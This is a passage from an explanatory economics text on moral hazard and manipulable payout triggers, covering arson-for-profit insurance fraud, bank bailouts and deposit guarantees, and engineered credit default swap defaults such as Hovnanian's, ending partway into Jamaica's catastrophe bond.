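The claims fitted the third pattern. The method assumes that the same precautions prevent both kinds of theft, which holds for locking a garage but not for taking the keys out of the ignition. Some of these owners may therefore have allowed a theft rather than arranged one. *Does Opportunistic Fraud in Automobile Theft Insurance Fluctuate with the Business Cycle?* (Dionne and Wang, 2011) found similar fraud in Taiwan, where it was worse during recessions.

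The other study found that injured workers in Quebec prolonged their time off when the province made their compensation more generous. Time off now cost them less, so they could have been responding to price in the ordinary way, as Mark Pauly thought insured patients did. *The Empirical Measure of Information Problems with Emphasis on Insurance Fraud* (2012), a survey of this research, goes further than Pauly and does not count such a response as moral hazard at all.

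Dionne and St-Michel (1991), in *Workers' Compensation and Moral Hazard*, found longer absences only for injuries that are hard to diagnose. If cheaper time off were the whole explanation, absences should have lengthened for every kind of injury. A doctor can see on an X-ray whether a broken arm has healed, but mostly has to take the patient's word for a sore back. The pattern suggests that some workers exaggerated or prolonged their pain, though the data could not distinguish them from workers who had faked or provoked the accident itself. Some may also have been going back to work too early under the old rules because they could not afford to stay at home until the pain stopped.

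### Requiring a stake in the property

The oldest safeguard in insurance law is the requirement of an *insurable interest*, meaning that the buyer of a policy must stand to lose something if the insured event happens. In the early eighteenth century, anyone in Britain could insure a ship he had no connection with and profit if it sank. Parliament blamed such policies for the fraudulent loss of many ships, and banned them on British ships and their cargoes in the Marine Insurance Act 1745. The Life Assurance Act 1774 extended the requirement to policies on people's lives and other events, and limited the payment to the value of the buyer's interest.

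The requirement excludes people who have nothing to lose, but Lanni owned his building and would have met it. The limit on payment would have stopped him if his insurer had measured his interest by the $5,000 he paid for the building. If the limit is based on the cost of rebuilding, an owner who paid less than that can profit from a fire.

Another Act of 1774, on fires in London, let insurers who suspected arson spend the money on rebuilding instead of paying the owner. In October 1978, American regulators discussed a similar policy, which would pay the full cost of rebuilding if the owner rebuilt and market value in cash otherwise. In the earlier example, the honest owner would get his 100 and a landlord who wanted to leave the neighborhood would get 60. This looks better than a plain cap, although an owner who wanted a newer building could still gain from a fire.

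Maryland's FAIR plan began limiting coverage to estimated market value in 1976, and its fire losses fell substantially. That is encouraging, but if the losses were measured in dollars, they would have fallen somewhat even with the same number of fires, because the plan paid less for each one.

### Proving that the owner did it

Insurers do not have to pay for a fire that the owner set on purpose. This causation test is fairly severe, because an owner who fails it has also lost the building. Suppose the owner in the example hires an arsonist for 2. He gains 38 if nobody finds out and loses 62 if the insurer does, so even without any criminal penalty, the fire is profitable on average only if the chance $p$ of being caught is below 38%. But the exclusion deters less as over-insurance grows. For a building worth $5,000 with a $250,000 policy, $p$ would have to be about 98% to deter the owner.

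In practice it was much lower. One man, who testified before the Senate subcommittee under the name Michael Smith, had burned more than 100 buildings around Minneapolis. He was caught only after residents saw him entering a house at night and reported him. He still escaped prosecution for arson, because Minnesota law then defined arson as a fire set without the owner's consent.

Insurers often did not try hard to prove arson. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Role of the Insurance Industry in Dealing with Arson-for-Profit* (1979) surveyed 15 large companies, and four admitted they might settle with a suspected arsonist if an investigation would cost too much. Settling can make sense for one claim, but arsonists learned which companies paid easily. Companies also had reason to be careful about accusing people, since one had to pay $4 million for giving the police damaging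 facts about a customer.

The insurer relies on an *adjuster* to inspect the damage and decide what the claim is worth. An adjuster who earns nothing from the claim should be neutral, but an owner who stands to make $200,000 can afford a bribe. An insurance company's head of security guessed that a quarter of adjusters would join a fraud if invited. A trade association replied that dishonesty was rare, and neither side had data. Joseph Carter, an adjuster convicted over an arson ring in Tampa, wanted insurers to bring in outside investigators for suspicious fires. He also described a building that its owners had bought for $30,000, insured for $290,000 and burned. Inspecting the building before selling that policy would have cost less than any investigation afterwards, but none of the 15 companies routinely made such inspections.

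### Deductibles and padded claims

A deductible gives the owner a reason to prevent a loss, but once the loss has happened it also gives him a reason to exaggerate it. In a 2001 study of car accidents, Dionne and Gagné compared drivers who had a $500 deductible with drivers who had a $250 one. When nobody outside the car had seen the accident, the drivers with the larger deductible reported losses 25% to 32% higher, or $628 to $812 more per claim, so they were recovering much more than the $250 difference in deductibles.

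Drivers with larger deductibles are less likely to report small accidents, which would raise their average claim even without fraud, but the researchers corrected for this. The gap disappeared when accidents were likely to have witnesses. Drivers choosing a deductible cannot know whether anyone will see their next accident, so padding is the best explanation. Insurers who want to use large deductibles should therefore check claims from unwitnessed accidents more closely, though an earlier study found that insurers detected only a third of the fraud in the claims they audited.

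### Warning signs before the fire

Fire destroys much of the evidence an adjuster needs, but a landlord planning arson often leaves signs beforehand. The Village Voice's *Arson for Hire* describes a pattern in which the owner bought a building, quickly cut off heat and hot water, then had a fire set at night in a top-floor apartment at the back. Tenants knew the heat was off long before any insurer did. According to Temple University (2025), they organized early-warning systems to identify buildings at risk and pressed insurers to crack down on the landlords.

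New York City later took a similar approach, setting up an Arson Strike Force of 50 fire marshals and 50 police officers. The force collected information from residents, sealed vacant buildings and developed an Arson Risk Prediction Index (City Limits). Investigators could use the index to decide where to look, but not as proof of arson, because many landlords who neglected the heating never burned their buildings.

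In *Fighting Fire*, an extract from the book, Ansfield (2025) credits tenants who pressured legislators, landlords and lenders with ending the arson wave. Nobody can say how much the warning systems contributed on their own, because insurers tightened their checks and new rules in 1980 reduced over-insurance at about the same time. Ellen and colleagues estimate that cities with early FAIR plans had 31% more fires than expected up to 1980 and 15% more afterwards. The later estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from either zero or 31%.

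Tighter checks could also have brought back the problem the FAIR plans were meant to solve. Federal officials resisted giving the plans more power to refuse applicants because they feared the plans would use it unfairly. GAO recommended checking the applicant's own background and the building's value. This would make it harder for an owner with three suspicious fires to get insurance, without shutting out honest owners on the same street.

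## Banks that expect to be rescued

Unlike a landlord who hires an arsonist to burn down his building, bank owners seldom want their bank to fail, since they usually lose their shares when it does. But they can still gain from risks that make failure more likely if someone else, such as the government or an insurance fund, will bear most of the loss.

### A gamble that loses money on average

Suppose a bank has loans worth 100 and owes its depositors 98, so its shareholders own the remaining 2. The bank could sell the loans and put the money into a property scheme that is equally likely to return 110 or 70.

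| | Keep the loans | Scheme succeeds | Scheme fails | Scheme on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's assets | 100 | 110 | 70 | 90 |
| Left for depositors | 98 | 98 | 70 | 84 |
| Left for shareholders | 2 | 12 | 0 | 6 |

The scheme loses 10 on average, but the shareholders gain 4 because they keep all the profit and can't lose more than their 2. The depositors, or whoever protects them, lose 14.

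Unprotected depositors who knew about the scheme would stop it by withdrawing their money. If they got back only 70 when it failed, they would need 126 when it succeeded to break even, but the bank would have only 110. Depositors who expect a rescue have no reason to withdraw, so the bank can go ahead.

A bank with more of its own money would turn the scheme down. If it owed only 80, its shareholders would be exchanging 20 for an equal chance of 30 or nothing, which is worth 15 on average. Shareholders break even when their stake is 10, so the banks with the strongest reason to gamble are those already close to failure.

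Owners also lose their future profits if the bank closes. Economists call the value of these profits the bank's *franchise value*. If the nearly insolvent bank's franchise value is 15, the scheme costs the owners 3.5 on average, and they should refuse it. A guarantee lets a bank borrow more cheaply, which raises its future profits and could make it more careful. But if the rescuer keeps the bank open under the same owners, they keep the 15 whatever happens, and the scheme is profitable for them again. We therefore can't tell from theory alone whether guarantees make banks take more risk.

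### Failing together

A healthy competitor can often buy a single failed bank, but when many banks fail at once, few buyers are left and the government is more likely to step in. Acharya and Yorulmazer, in *Too many to fail*, show that this gives banks a reason to take the same risks as each other.

Suppose two banks can each lend to property developers in the north or the south. Each region has an independent 10% chance of a crash that would ruin any bank lending there. If the banks choose different regions, each has a 9% chance of failing alone, and there is a 1% chance that both fail. If they choose the same region, neither ever fails alone, but there is a 10% chance that both fail. Let $R$ be the value of a rescue to a bank's owners, and $G$ their gain from buying a failed competitor cheaply. Apart from its ordinary profits, each bank can expect

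$$0.01R + 0.09G$$

if they choose different regions and $0.10R$ if they choose the same one. They prefer the same region whenever $R > G$.

Each bank is still 10% likely to fail, but a joint failure, which triggers a rescue, has become ten times as likely. A causation test would not help much here, because with fifty banks instead of two, each could truthfully say that it had made ordinary loans and that the crisis would have happened without it.

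Acharya and Yorulmazer conclude that small banks have a stronger incentive to herd than large ones. A very large bank may expect a rescue even if it fails alone, but a small bank may expect one only if other banks fail too.

*Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (Farhi and Tirole, 2012) reaches a similar result through a different mechanism. Banks often borrow for short periods and lend for long ones, which is profitable until they cannot renew their own loans. A central bank can help by cutting interest rates, but a cut affects the whole economy and costs the same however many banks need it. Suppose a cut costs 50, and each bank failure would cost the economy 4. The central bank would let 10 banks fail, since that costs 40, but it would cut rates to save 20. Borrowing short is therefore risky for a bank when few others do it. When many do, the bank can expect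 a rate cut, and being careful would mean giving up profit for protection it will not need.

In this model, breaking up large banks achieves nothing, because the smaller banks would still take the same risks together. Farhi and Tirole recommend limits on short-term debt, starting with the institutions that the authorities would be most tempted to save. Before the 2008 crisis, some banks kept large amounts of such debt off their books. In January 2007, funds that ABN Amro had promised to support owed short-term debt equal to about twice the bank's own capital, and they had to renew it roughly every month.

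There is evidence that governments behave as these models assume. Brown and Dinç (*Too Many to Fail?*, 2011) studied bank failures in 21 emerging-market countries in the 1990s and found that governments were less likely to close or take over a failing bank when the banking system was weak. It is harder to show that banks copy each other because they expect to be rescued. Charles Prince, the head of Citigroup, said in 2007 that "as long as the music is playing, you have to get up and dance", but he may have been thinking more about losing business to competitors than about a rescue.

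### Rescues and guarantees in Germany

Rescued banks have usually taken more risk than others, because only banks in trouble are rescued. To find out whether the prospect of rescue encourages risk, researchers need something that changes the chance of a rescue without otherwise affecting the bank.

In *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard*, Dam and Koetter (2012) used regional politics to study whether expecting a rescue led German banks to take more risk. Their data covered 1995 to 2006, when insurance funds run by the banks' own associations carried out the rescues. Local politicians had influence over many of these decisions, and rescues were rarer around state elections. In an average year, about 8% of the 3,517 banks got into serious trouble. The funds rescued roughly three-quarters of the troubled banks, and the rest had to merge with other banks.

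A bank's chance of serious trouble rose from 6.6% to 9.4% as its expected chance of rescue rose from one standard deviation below average to one above. *Bank bailouts, interventions, and moral hazard* (2011), an earlier version of the study, put those two levels at a 38% and an 89% chance of rescue.

The method fails if elections also change how banks lend, and government-owned banks are known to lend more in election years. However, the effect remained when Dam and Koetter left out the government-owned savings banks. A generous fund might also classify more banks as in trouble, but banks with better prospects of rescue also had more bad loans, which is harder to explain by looser classification.

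Germany's local governments used to guarantee the debts of savings banks. Private banks complained to the European Commission that this was unfair, and in July 2001 Germany agreed to end the guarantee. *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2010) compared the accounts of 87,702 business customers of 452 savings banks before and after the agreement. Afterwards the average borrower's credit score was 7.5% better and the average loan was 17.2% smaller. The banks also charged about half a percentage point more interest, even though their borrowers were safer.

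During Germany's recession of 2002 and 2003, lending became riskier at a comparison group of banks that had never had the guarantee, so the recession probably doesn't explain why the savings banks became more cautious. The savings banks that had gained most from the guarantee also became more cautious than the others. Both findings suggest that the guarantee had encouraged risky lending.

The same agreement covered the Landesbanken, large regional banks that the savings banks partly own, but the result was the opposite. *Government Guarantees and Bank Risk Taking Incentives* (Fischer, Hainz and colleagues, 2014) found that after July 2001 the Landesbanken lent to riskier companies than other banks did and charged them less. The change was greatest at the Landesbanken that expected their credit ratings to fall the most.

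The timing of the reform probably explains this. The Landesbanken could keep issuing guaranteed bonds until July 2005, so their lenders had no reason to worry for four years. But the banks' owners already knew that future profits would be lower, so they had less to lose. Like the Quebec drivers whose replacement cover was about to run out, they had a reason to use the protection while it lasted. The banks issued far more bonds and expanded into short-term debt backed by mortgages and other loans, a market that collapsed in 2007. Fischer and colleagues advise governments against long transitions when they end a guarantee.

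Körner and Schnabel (2013), in *Abolishing Public Guarantees in the Absence of Market Discipline*, disagree with Gropp and colleagues about the savings banks. They found that the Landesbanken passed on their higher borrowing costs to the savings banks, which then took more risk. Gropp and colleagues, whose data on individual borrowers are unusually detailed, found safer lending in regions where the local Landesbank's rating had fallen furthest. The disagreement is still a reason not to treat the savings banks as a settled case.

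A guarantee might also affect the banks that lack it. *The impact of state guarantees on banks' risk-taking* (Hakenes and Schnabel, 2006) reports that protected banks took no more risk than before, while their competitors took more. A protected bank can offer better terms because it borrows cheaply. This reduces its competitors' profits, so they have less to lose by taking risks. On this theory, the unprotected German banks should have become safer after 2001. They did not, though the recession may have hidden the effect.

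### American banks approved for aid in 2008

In October 2008 the US Treasury began buying shares in banks to give them more capital. It eventually invested $205 billion in 707 institutions. Duchin and Sosyura (2012), in *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios*, used company filings to find out which of 521 listed institutions had applied. Officials approved 329 of the 416 applicants.

After approval, these banks became more willing to grant mortgages that were large relative to the borrower's income. Their approval rate for such loans rose by 4.9 percentage points compared with similar banks that officials had turned down. The approved banks' ratio of capital to assets improved by 13.6%, but their estimated risk of default rose by 21.4%. Regulators could easily miss the added risk because their standard ratios treat many loans of the same type alike, so the ratios may not change when a bank replaces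 a safe mortgage with a risky one.

Fifty-one of the approved institutions turned down the Treasury's money and increased their risk in much the same way, so the money does not seem to have been the main cause. Duchin and Sosyura think banks took approval as a sign that the government would probably help them again.

Officials did not choose banks at random, however. A weak bank that was refused help might cut its risks out of fear and make the approved banks look reckless by comparison. Duchin and Sosyura compared banks with similar finances and allowed for political connections that affected approval, but some of the difference may still come from refused banks becoming more cautious.

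Berger, Roman and Sedunov (2017), in *Do Bank Bailouts Reduce or Increase Systemic Risk?*, found that the same aid reduced the danger banks posed to the rest of the financial system, mainly by giving them more capital to absorb losses. This does not necessarily contradict Duchin and Sosyura, because a bank with more capital can become more likely to fail and still do less damage to others.

### Why refusing a rescue is difficult

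Panic can destroy a sound bank. Suppose a bank has loans worth 100 and owes its depositors 90. If they all want their money on the same day, the bank may have to sell the loans quickly for 80, and it then fails. The depositors were right to run, but only because everyone else did. A believable promise of help can prevent such a run without anyone spending money.

A government that rescues banks also has to consider how they will behave afterwards. Suppose a rescue costs 30, while letting the banks fail costs 100. If banks expect a rescue, they take more risk and a crisis comes every ten years, costing 3 a year on average. If they believe there will be no rescue, a crisis comes every fifty years, costing 2 a year on average. The government would do better to promise never to rescue anyone. But the banks don't believe this promise, because they can work out that breaking it would save the government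 70 once a crisis begins.

Economists call a policy like this *time inconsistent* because the government will want to abandon it when the time comes to apply it. *Bailouts, Time Inconsistency, and Optimal Regulation* (Chari and Kehoe, 2013) models a government that would leave private contracts alone if it could commit to its policies in advance, but it cannot make that commitment.

Even a government that could commit to refusing rescues might be wrong to do so. If crises still came every 25 years when banks expected no rescue, refusing would cost 4 a year, and rescuing would be the better policy despite the extra risk it encourages. Nobody knows the real numbers well enough to say which case applies.

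In 2008 the US government helped to rescue the investment bank Bear Stearns in March, then let Lehman Brothers fail in September. Hett and Schmidt found that investors distinguished less between riskier and safer banks after the first decision, and hardly at all after the second. The panic after Lehman's failure was so severe that governments rescued many other banks, and investors probably concluded that no government would let a bank like Lehman fail again.

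### Bagehot's rule and other safeguards

Walter Bagehot, the editor of *The Economist*, proposed the best-known safeguard in *Lombard Street* (1873). He argued that in a panic the central bank should lend freely, at a high interest rate, to anyone who can offer good collateral. The lending stops the panic. The collateral requirement should exclude insolvent banks, because they do not have enough sound assets to pledge. The high rate discourages banks that could borrow elsewhere.

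In terms of the earlier formula, the high rate reduces the gain $B$ without making the trigger harder to fire. This is a considerable advantage, because most of the other safeguards in these cases force a choice between ignoring real emergencies and acting on false ones. However, collateral is hard to judge during a panic, when asset values are so uncertain. A high rate may also deter banks that need the money, because borrowing at that rate makes them look weak.

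*Capital requirements* make banks fund more of their lending with shareholders' money. In the first example, a bank with 10 of its own would have had no reason to choose the property scheme, but a riskier scheme would still tempt it. If the bank owed 80 and could take an equal chance of 140 or 40, its shareholders would get 30 on average instead of 20. Banks can therefore get around a requirement that ignores how risky their loans are, as Duchin and Sosyura observed.

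Regulators can also limit dividends to stop a weak bank from paying its remaining safe money to shareholders and leaving creditors with the risk. According to *Payout Restrictions and Bank Risk Shifting*, such limits should make a bank's debt safer and its shares less valuable.

Rescuers often insist that shareholders lose everything. This is fair, and it protects the franchise-value incentive because owners lose the bank's future profits. But it does little to restrain the owners of a bank with almost no value left. The shareholders in the first example already stood to get nothing if the scheme failed, and it was still worth trying for them.

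Personal consequences for managers may work better. The 2011 version of Dam and Koetter's study compared the actions that German supervisors took. Warnings did not reduce the effect of expected rescues on risk. Interfering with management, for instance by rejecting appointments or limiting what managers could do, did reduce it. Fines also reduced it, but less reliably. When risk was measured in other ways, fines usually still helped, but action against managers did not.

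Governments have also tried to make bank failures less damaging. After 2008 the United States and the European Union introduced *resolution plans*, which explain how the authorities could close or sell a large bank while keeping its payments running. American banks write their own plans, while in the European Union the authorities write them. In many cases the authorities can also make bondholders bear losses, as some Credit Suisse bondholders did in 2023. A paper published by the Federalist Society describes the aim as replacing "too big to fail" with "safe to fail".

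Resolution plans address the cause of the broken promise. If a plan reduced the cost of letting the banks fail from 100 to 25, the government would no longer save money by paying 30 for a rescue. But a plan that works for one bank may not work for twenty at once, because it may depend on finding a buyer.

Some officials prefer to be vague about which banks they would save, because a bank that is unsure of a rescue has more reason to be careful. In Dam and Koetter's model, a regulator that cannot make binding promises has no other way to reduce moral hazard. But banks can learn from earlier rescues, which made future ones in the same state more likely in the German data, so each rescue makes the policy less vague. Uncertainty can also start a panic among depositors, who have to guess whether the government will protect them.

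Calomiris and Khan (2015), in *An Assessment of TARP Assistance to Financial Institutions*, suggest designing the terms of a rescue in advance, when officials have time to think and politics matters less. This would at least let a government set the price of help before it needs to give any, though it could still abandon the terms under pressure.

### Silicon Valley Bank

On March 9, 2023, customers of California's Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, according to Carvalho (2023). The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits only up to $250,000. Cyprus Mail's *Experts flag moral hazard risk as US intervenes in SVB crisis* (2023) reported that 89% of the bank's deposits were uninsured at the end of 2022.

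US law normally requires the FDIC to deal with a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least, which often means that uninsured depositors lose money. The law makes an exception for threats to the whole banking system. According to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, the Treasury Secretary and the boards of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve must agree to use this exception, after consulting the President. This looks like a well-designed trigger, because several bodies have to agree and the bank has no vote.

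They agreed within three days and announced on Sunday, March 12, that all depositors at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank, which had also failed, would get their money back in full. None of the officials stood to receive any of this money, but all of them could expect blame if there were a nationwide panic. Requiring several officials to sign off protects much less against a fear they all share than against one official's self-interest.

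Officials did not rescue the shareholders or senior managers. *Treasury, Fed, and FDIC Issue Joint Statement* (2023) also said that taxpayers would bear no losses. The FDIC recovered the cost of protecting a careless bank's uninsured deposits through a special charge on other banks, including some careful ones.

The Federal Reserve also offered loans to other banks, which WilmerHale's *Treasury, Federal Reserve, and FDIC Take Actions to Protect Bank Depositors* (2023) describes as liquidity support. The loans followed only part of Bagehot's rule. The collateral was mostly government bonds and similar securities, which were unlikely to default. But the Federal Reserve valued them at face value even though many had fallen in price, so a bank could borrow 100 against a bond it could have sold for only 85. The interest rate was also low.

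The measures may well have prevented a wider panic. GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025) found that withdrawals from all but the 25 largest commercial banks slowed within a week and stabilized the week after. GAO could not determine what would have happened without the measures.

The customers who ran clearly did not count on a rescue. They panicked because they believed the government would stick to the old deposit insurance limit, but it did not. In American Banker's *Regulators opened can of worms with Silicon Valley-Signature rescues*, the law professor Saule Omarova said the government had in effect guaranteed all large business deposits.

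That guarantee did not extend to every bank. When the First National Bank of Lindsay, a small bank in Oklahoma, failed in 2024, its uninsured depositors faced losses. Ashar (2025) argues that this difference in treatment could push customers toward larger banks. A promise not to rescue is evidently believable when a small bank fails alone, but it is least believable for large banks and for small banks that fail together.

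Reform has been slow. In January 2025 GAO was still describing changes to deposit insurance and capital requirements as proposals. Later that year Senators Bill Hagerty and Angela Alsobrooks introduced a bill to insure up to $10 million in payment accounts that earn no interest, except at the very largest banks. In November 2025 regulators relaxed one of the capital requirements for the largest banks, effective April 2026. They said the requirement had discouraged banks from holding safe government bonds, but relaxing it also lets the banks operate with less of their shareholders' money.

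Raising the insurance limit would give more depositors a reason to ignore what their bank is doing. But the government has already shown that it may protect them anyway, and it can charge for insurance in advance. In the first example, shareholders charged more than 4 for taking the gamble would not have taken it. The insurer would have to recognize the gamble in time to charge for it, though, and the American banks approved for aid had increased their risk without it showing in their capital ratios.

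## Financial contracts that pay when an event is declared

The officials who protected Silicon Valley Bank's depositors decided to do so over a weekend. The parties to a financial contract can instead define the trigger for payment years in advance. Both sides then know what event would require payment, so they also know what they would have to arrange to cause one.

### Credit default swaps

A *credit default swap* works much like insurance on a company's debt. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller pays out if the company goes bankrupt or fails to pay its lenders. ISDA's *Function, Governance and Membership of the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees* (2024) is a law firm's review for the International Swaps and Derivatives Association, the trade body that publishes the standard contracts. It notes that the buyer need not own any of the company's debt. In 1745 Britain banned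 people from insuring ships in which they had no stake, but a hedge fund can buy protection on a company it has never lent to.

After a default, an auction sets a price for the company's cheapest eligible debt, and the seller pays the difference between that price and face value. If the debt fetches 40 cents on the dollar, a buyer with $10 million of protection receives $6 million. The cheapest debt sets the payout because buyers used to settle by handing over a bond of their choice for its full face value, and they chose the cheapest.

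In standard North American contracts, a missed payment counts as a default once it reaches $1 million. A large company can miss a payment of that size without giving its other lenders the right to demand repayment.

### Hovnanian's missed payment

Hovnanian, an American homebuilder, had bonds due in 2019. The terms of its other debts barred it from repaying most of those bonds with its own cash, so it had to borrow. GSO Capital Partners, the credit arm of the investment firm Blackstone, was willing to lend. According to K&L Gates' *By Indirections Find Directions Out* (2018), GSO also held $333 million of default protection on Hovnanian that would pay nothing if the company kept up its payments.

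The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Memorandum Opinion and Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2018) describes the deal, which Hovnanian announced in December 2017:

1. GSO would refinance Hovnanian's debt on terms cheaper than the market offered.
2. A Hovnanian subsidiary would buy $26 million of the company's own 8% bonds.
3. Hovnanian would skip the next half-year's interest on those bonds, $1.04 million, although it had the money. It would pay all the other holders of the same bonds.
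4. The missed payment would be just large enough to trigger the swaps and far too small to put Hovnanian in default on its other debts.
5. Hovnanian would issue new bonds that paid only 5% and did not fall due until 2040. These would trade well below face value and so increase the payout on the swaps.

By late March 2018 the 2040 bonds were trading at about 32 cents on the dollar and Hovnanian's next cheapest debt at about 82, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Unconventional CDS Credit Events* (2018). At 32 cents, $333 million of protection would pay about $226 million, compared with about $60 million at 82 cents. Most of GSO's potential gain therefore came from the design of the 2040 bonds.

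In the earlier formula, GSO's cost $c$ was mainly the interest it gave up by lending cheaply. Hovnanian lost nothing by failing to pay its own subsidiary. The swap sellers would have paid for the whole arrangement.

One of those sellers was Solus, a hedge fund that thought the market overestimated Hovnanian's risk of default. By December 2017 it had sold $260.5 million of protection. Solus had also offered Hovnanian a cheap loan, with a clause that would have put the company in default on that loan if it triggered the swaps. Both funds were thus competing to control whether Hovnanian triggered the swaps, and Hovnanian, which held no swaps itself, took the better offer.

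Solus sued in January 2018 and asked for an injunction to stop the deal. Judge Laura Taylor Swain refused. She reasoned that money could compensate Solus if it won later, and that ISDA could change its contracts if engineered defaults became a problem. She did not decide whether the deal was lawful.

Hovnanian skipped the payment on May 1. On May 30, near the end of the contract's 30-day grace period, Solus announced a settlement. GSO released Hovnanian from its promise not to pay, Hovnanian paid the same day, and the swaps were never triggered. Hovnanian kept its cheap financing. Because the parties settled, no court ruled on the market manipulation claim.

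### The case for the deal

GSO Capital Partners (2018) argued in its court brief that the deal had deceived nobody and breached no contract. It said that Hovnanian had published the terms, including the planned default, and that Solus was a sophisticated investor that knew of two earlier deals of this kind. The industry committee that rules on defaults had decided that both triggered the swaps. In one of those deals, the Spanish gaming company Codere paid its interest two days late in 2013 by arrangement with Blackstone. GSO also pointed out that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had proposed a rule against manipulating swap payments in 2010 but had not adopted it.

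This was a strong argument under the rules at the time. But the disclosure was less complete than GSO suggested. K&L Gates noted that Hovnanian did not appear to have revealed the size of GSO's position.

Others defended such deals on economic grounds. LSTA (2019), a trade body for the loan market, quotes the columnist Matt Levine, who called them a way for real companies to get financing at the expense of swap sellers "to whom the company owes nothing". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *CDS Market Integrity After Hovnanian* (2018) reported that GSO's expert witness thought sellers could charge more to cover the risk. The article added that the market seemed calm and that there had been no widespread demand for new rules. Six days after the article appeared, ISDA's board warned that such defaults could harm the market.

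Sellers probably could have priced in the risk of engineered defaults, but honest buyers would have paid for it. Suppose a company has a 2% chance each year of a real default that pays 60 for every 100 of protection. A fair fee is 1.2 a year. If there is also a 1% chance of an engineered default that pays 68, the fair fee rises to 1.88. A bank that wants to protect a loan then pays over 50% more, and most of the increase is unrelated to whether the company can repay the loan. K&L Gates compared selling this protection to selling property insurance to owners who may destroy the building and also influence its valuation.

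### The 2019 amendment

Robert Pickel, a former head of ISDA who testified for Solus, had warned that a ban on engineered defaults would be hard to write. He said that traders want a clear rule, but identifying such a default would require examining what the company intended.

ISDA responded with its *2019 Narrowly Tailored Credit Event Supplement*, under which a missed payment does not count unless it directly or indirectly results from, or results in, "a deterioration in the creditworthiness or financial condition" of the company. This differs from criminal law's causation tests, which depend on whether the defendant brought about the emergency. Under ISDA's test, a company that is really failing still triggers its swaps, whoever gains from it.

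Intent comes back in the guidance, which lists six signs that a missed payment should not count:

- The company agreed to miss the payment, and an essential purpose was to benefit a buyer or seller of swaps.
- As part of that agreement, it issued new debt that was likely to be the cheapest, or a lot of extra eligible debt.
- Its other lenders gained no general right to demand early repayment.
- It had enough money to pay, and there was no sign of a clerical or technical fault.
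- It made the payment soon after the grace period ended.
- It owed the money only to affiliates or others who were unlikely to enforce the debt.

Hovnanian's plan showed five of the six signs, all except the late payment. Signs pointing the other way include hiring insolvency advisers, failing to refinance, and missing a payment to many separate lenders.

A second change allows debt that a company issues at a deep discount to be counted at less than its face value, which is meant to remove the profit from creating such debt.

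The amendment took effect in January 2020. Clifford Chance's *Narrowly Tailored Credit Event Amendments Implemented at Last* (2020) reports that more than 1,300 firms had adopted it for their existing contracts. It became the standard for new swaps on companies, but not for swaps on governments.

The test can deny a payout to honest buyers because, according to the guidance, it may exclude missed payments that nobody arranged if their cause was something other than financial trouble. The committee may presume that a missed payment counts unless it has information to the contrary, and it has no duty to investigate, so a secret agreement could pass. A deal like Hovnanian's would be hard to keep secret, though, because the company had to explain the terms to its bondholders.

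The amendment also does not address sellers who prevent a default. *ISDA's Proposed Rules Aimed At Manufactured Defaults* (2019), by Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that represented Solus, gives the example of RadioShack, an electronics chain. Sellers of protection on RadioShack joined a rescue that kept it going until their swaps expired in December 2014. The newspaper publisher McClatchy agreed with a seller to move its debts to a subsidiary that the swaps did not cover, which would have left buyers paying for protection against a default that could hardly happen. A test of missed payments cannot detect either method, because the company the swaps cover never misses a payment.

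In 2023 the SEC adopted a rule that bans manipulating the price of these swaps or the payments under them. The law firm Alston & Bird (2023) calls this ban the most groundbreaking part of the rule. Peirce (2023), an SEC commissioner, objected that it was too broad, and LSTA complained that it left unclear which strategies were illegal.

### The committee that decides

Until 2009 each buyer had to notify each seller of a default, and sellers sometimes disputed it. Now one of five regional *determinations committees* decides whether a default has occurred for everyone who uses the standard contracts. DC Administration Services' *DC Secretary Announces Annual Determinations Committees Outcome* (2026) lists the voting members for the Americas as eight banks or securities dealers and three investment firms. All may hold swaps that depend on the decision. IFR's *CDS panel set to add independent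 committee* (2025) quotes a speaker at an industry meeting that year who complained that the committee "marks its own homework".

The main protection is a rule that sends important questions to three outside experts unless at least 80% of the voters agree. When all 11 members vote, any three can force an outside review, and the eight dealers cannot reach 80% by themselves.

In its review for ISDA, the law firm Linklaters counted 142 questions over five years. The committees answered about 20% within a week and 57% within 30 days, but some answers took several months. Most of the people Linklaters consulted thought the decisions were generally right, but the review acknowledges that nine of the organizations consulted were committee members.

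The voting rule proved useful in 2025, when the committee could not agree on whether a restructuring of the packaging company Ardagh had triggered swaps worth more than $3.5 billion. The outside panel unanimously agreed with the minority that it had. Jones Day, which argued for that minority, reports in *Important Guidance On Restructuring Credit Event Triggers Under ISDA Definitions* (2025) that this was the first referral to an outside panel in almost a decade. Under simple majority voting, the committee would have reached what the panel considered the wrong answer. But the panel ruled on December 15, more than two months after the date by which it found that the event had occurred.

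The 2019 amendment made the members' conflicts of interest more important. In 2018 the committee could not consider anyone's motives, and it declined even to discuss whether it had the discretion to exclude an artificially cheap bond. It now has to judge why a company missed a payment, and conflicts of interest can bias that judgment more easily than a decision about whether a $1 million threshold was met.

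The industry has begun to consider taking the decision away from traders. In October 2025 the Credit Derivatives Governance Committee (2025), which now controls the rules, voted to look for a new administrator on the premise that market participants would generally no longer make the decisions. It chose S&P Global Market Intelligence, and ISDA (2026) spoke of moving to a decision-making body without market participants. But the committee's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding the Appointment of S&P Global Market Intelligence* (2026) says nobody has yet approved such a change, which would need a public consultation and a supermajority vote.

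Outside review also has problems. According to minutes from the Credit Derivatives Governance Committee (2026), members discussed sending some questions straight to the outside panel, partly because the current procedure is adversarial and can become slow and expensive.

### Jamaica's hurricane bond

Although Hovnanian's swaps had a precise numerical trigger, GSO could exploit it because Hovnanian controlled the number. A government that insures itself against hurricanes can avoid this problem by tying the payout to a number that nobody controls.

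In 2024, the World Bank issued a *catastrophe bond* that covered Jamaica against hurricanes. Investors put up $150 million and received interest. If a severe enough hurricane struck before the bond matured, Jamaica would receive some or all of their money. The bond had a *parametric trigger*, which is tied to a measured quantity rather than the loss suffered. In this case it was the air pressure at the storm's center, which is lower in stronger storms. The terms divided the area around the island into boxes and set a pressure threshold for each.

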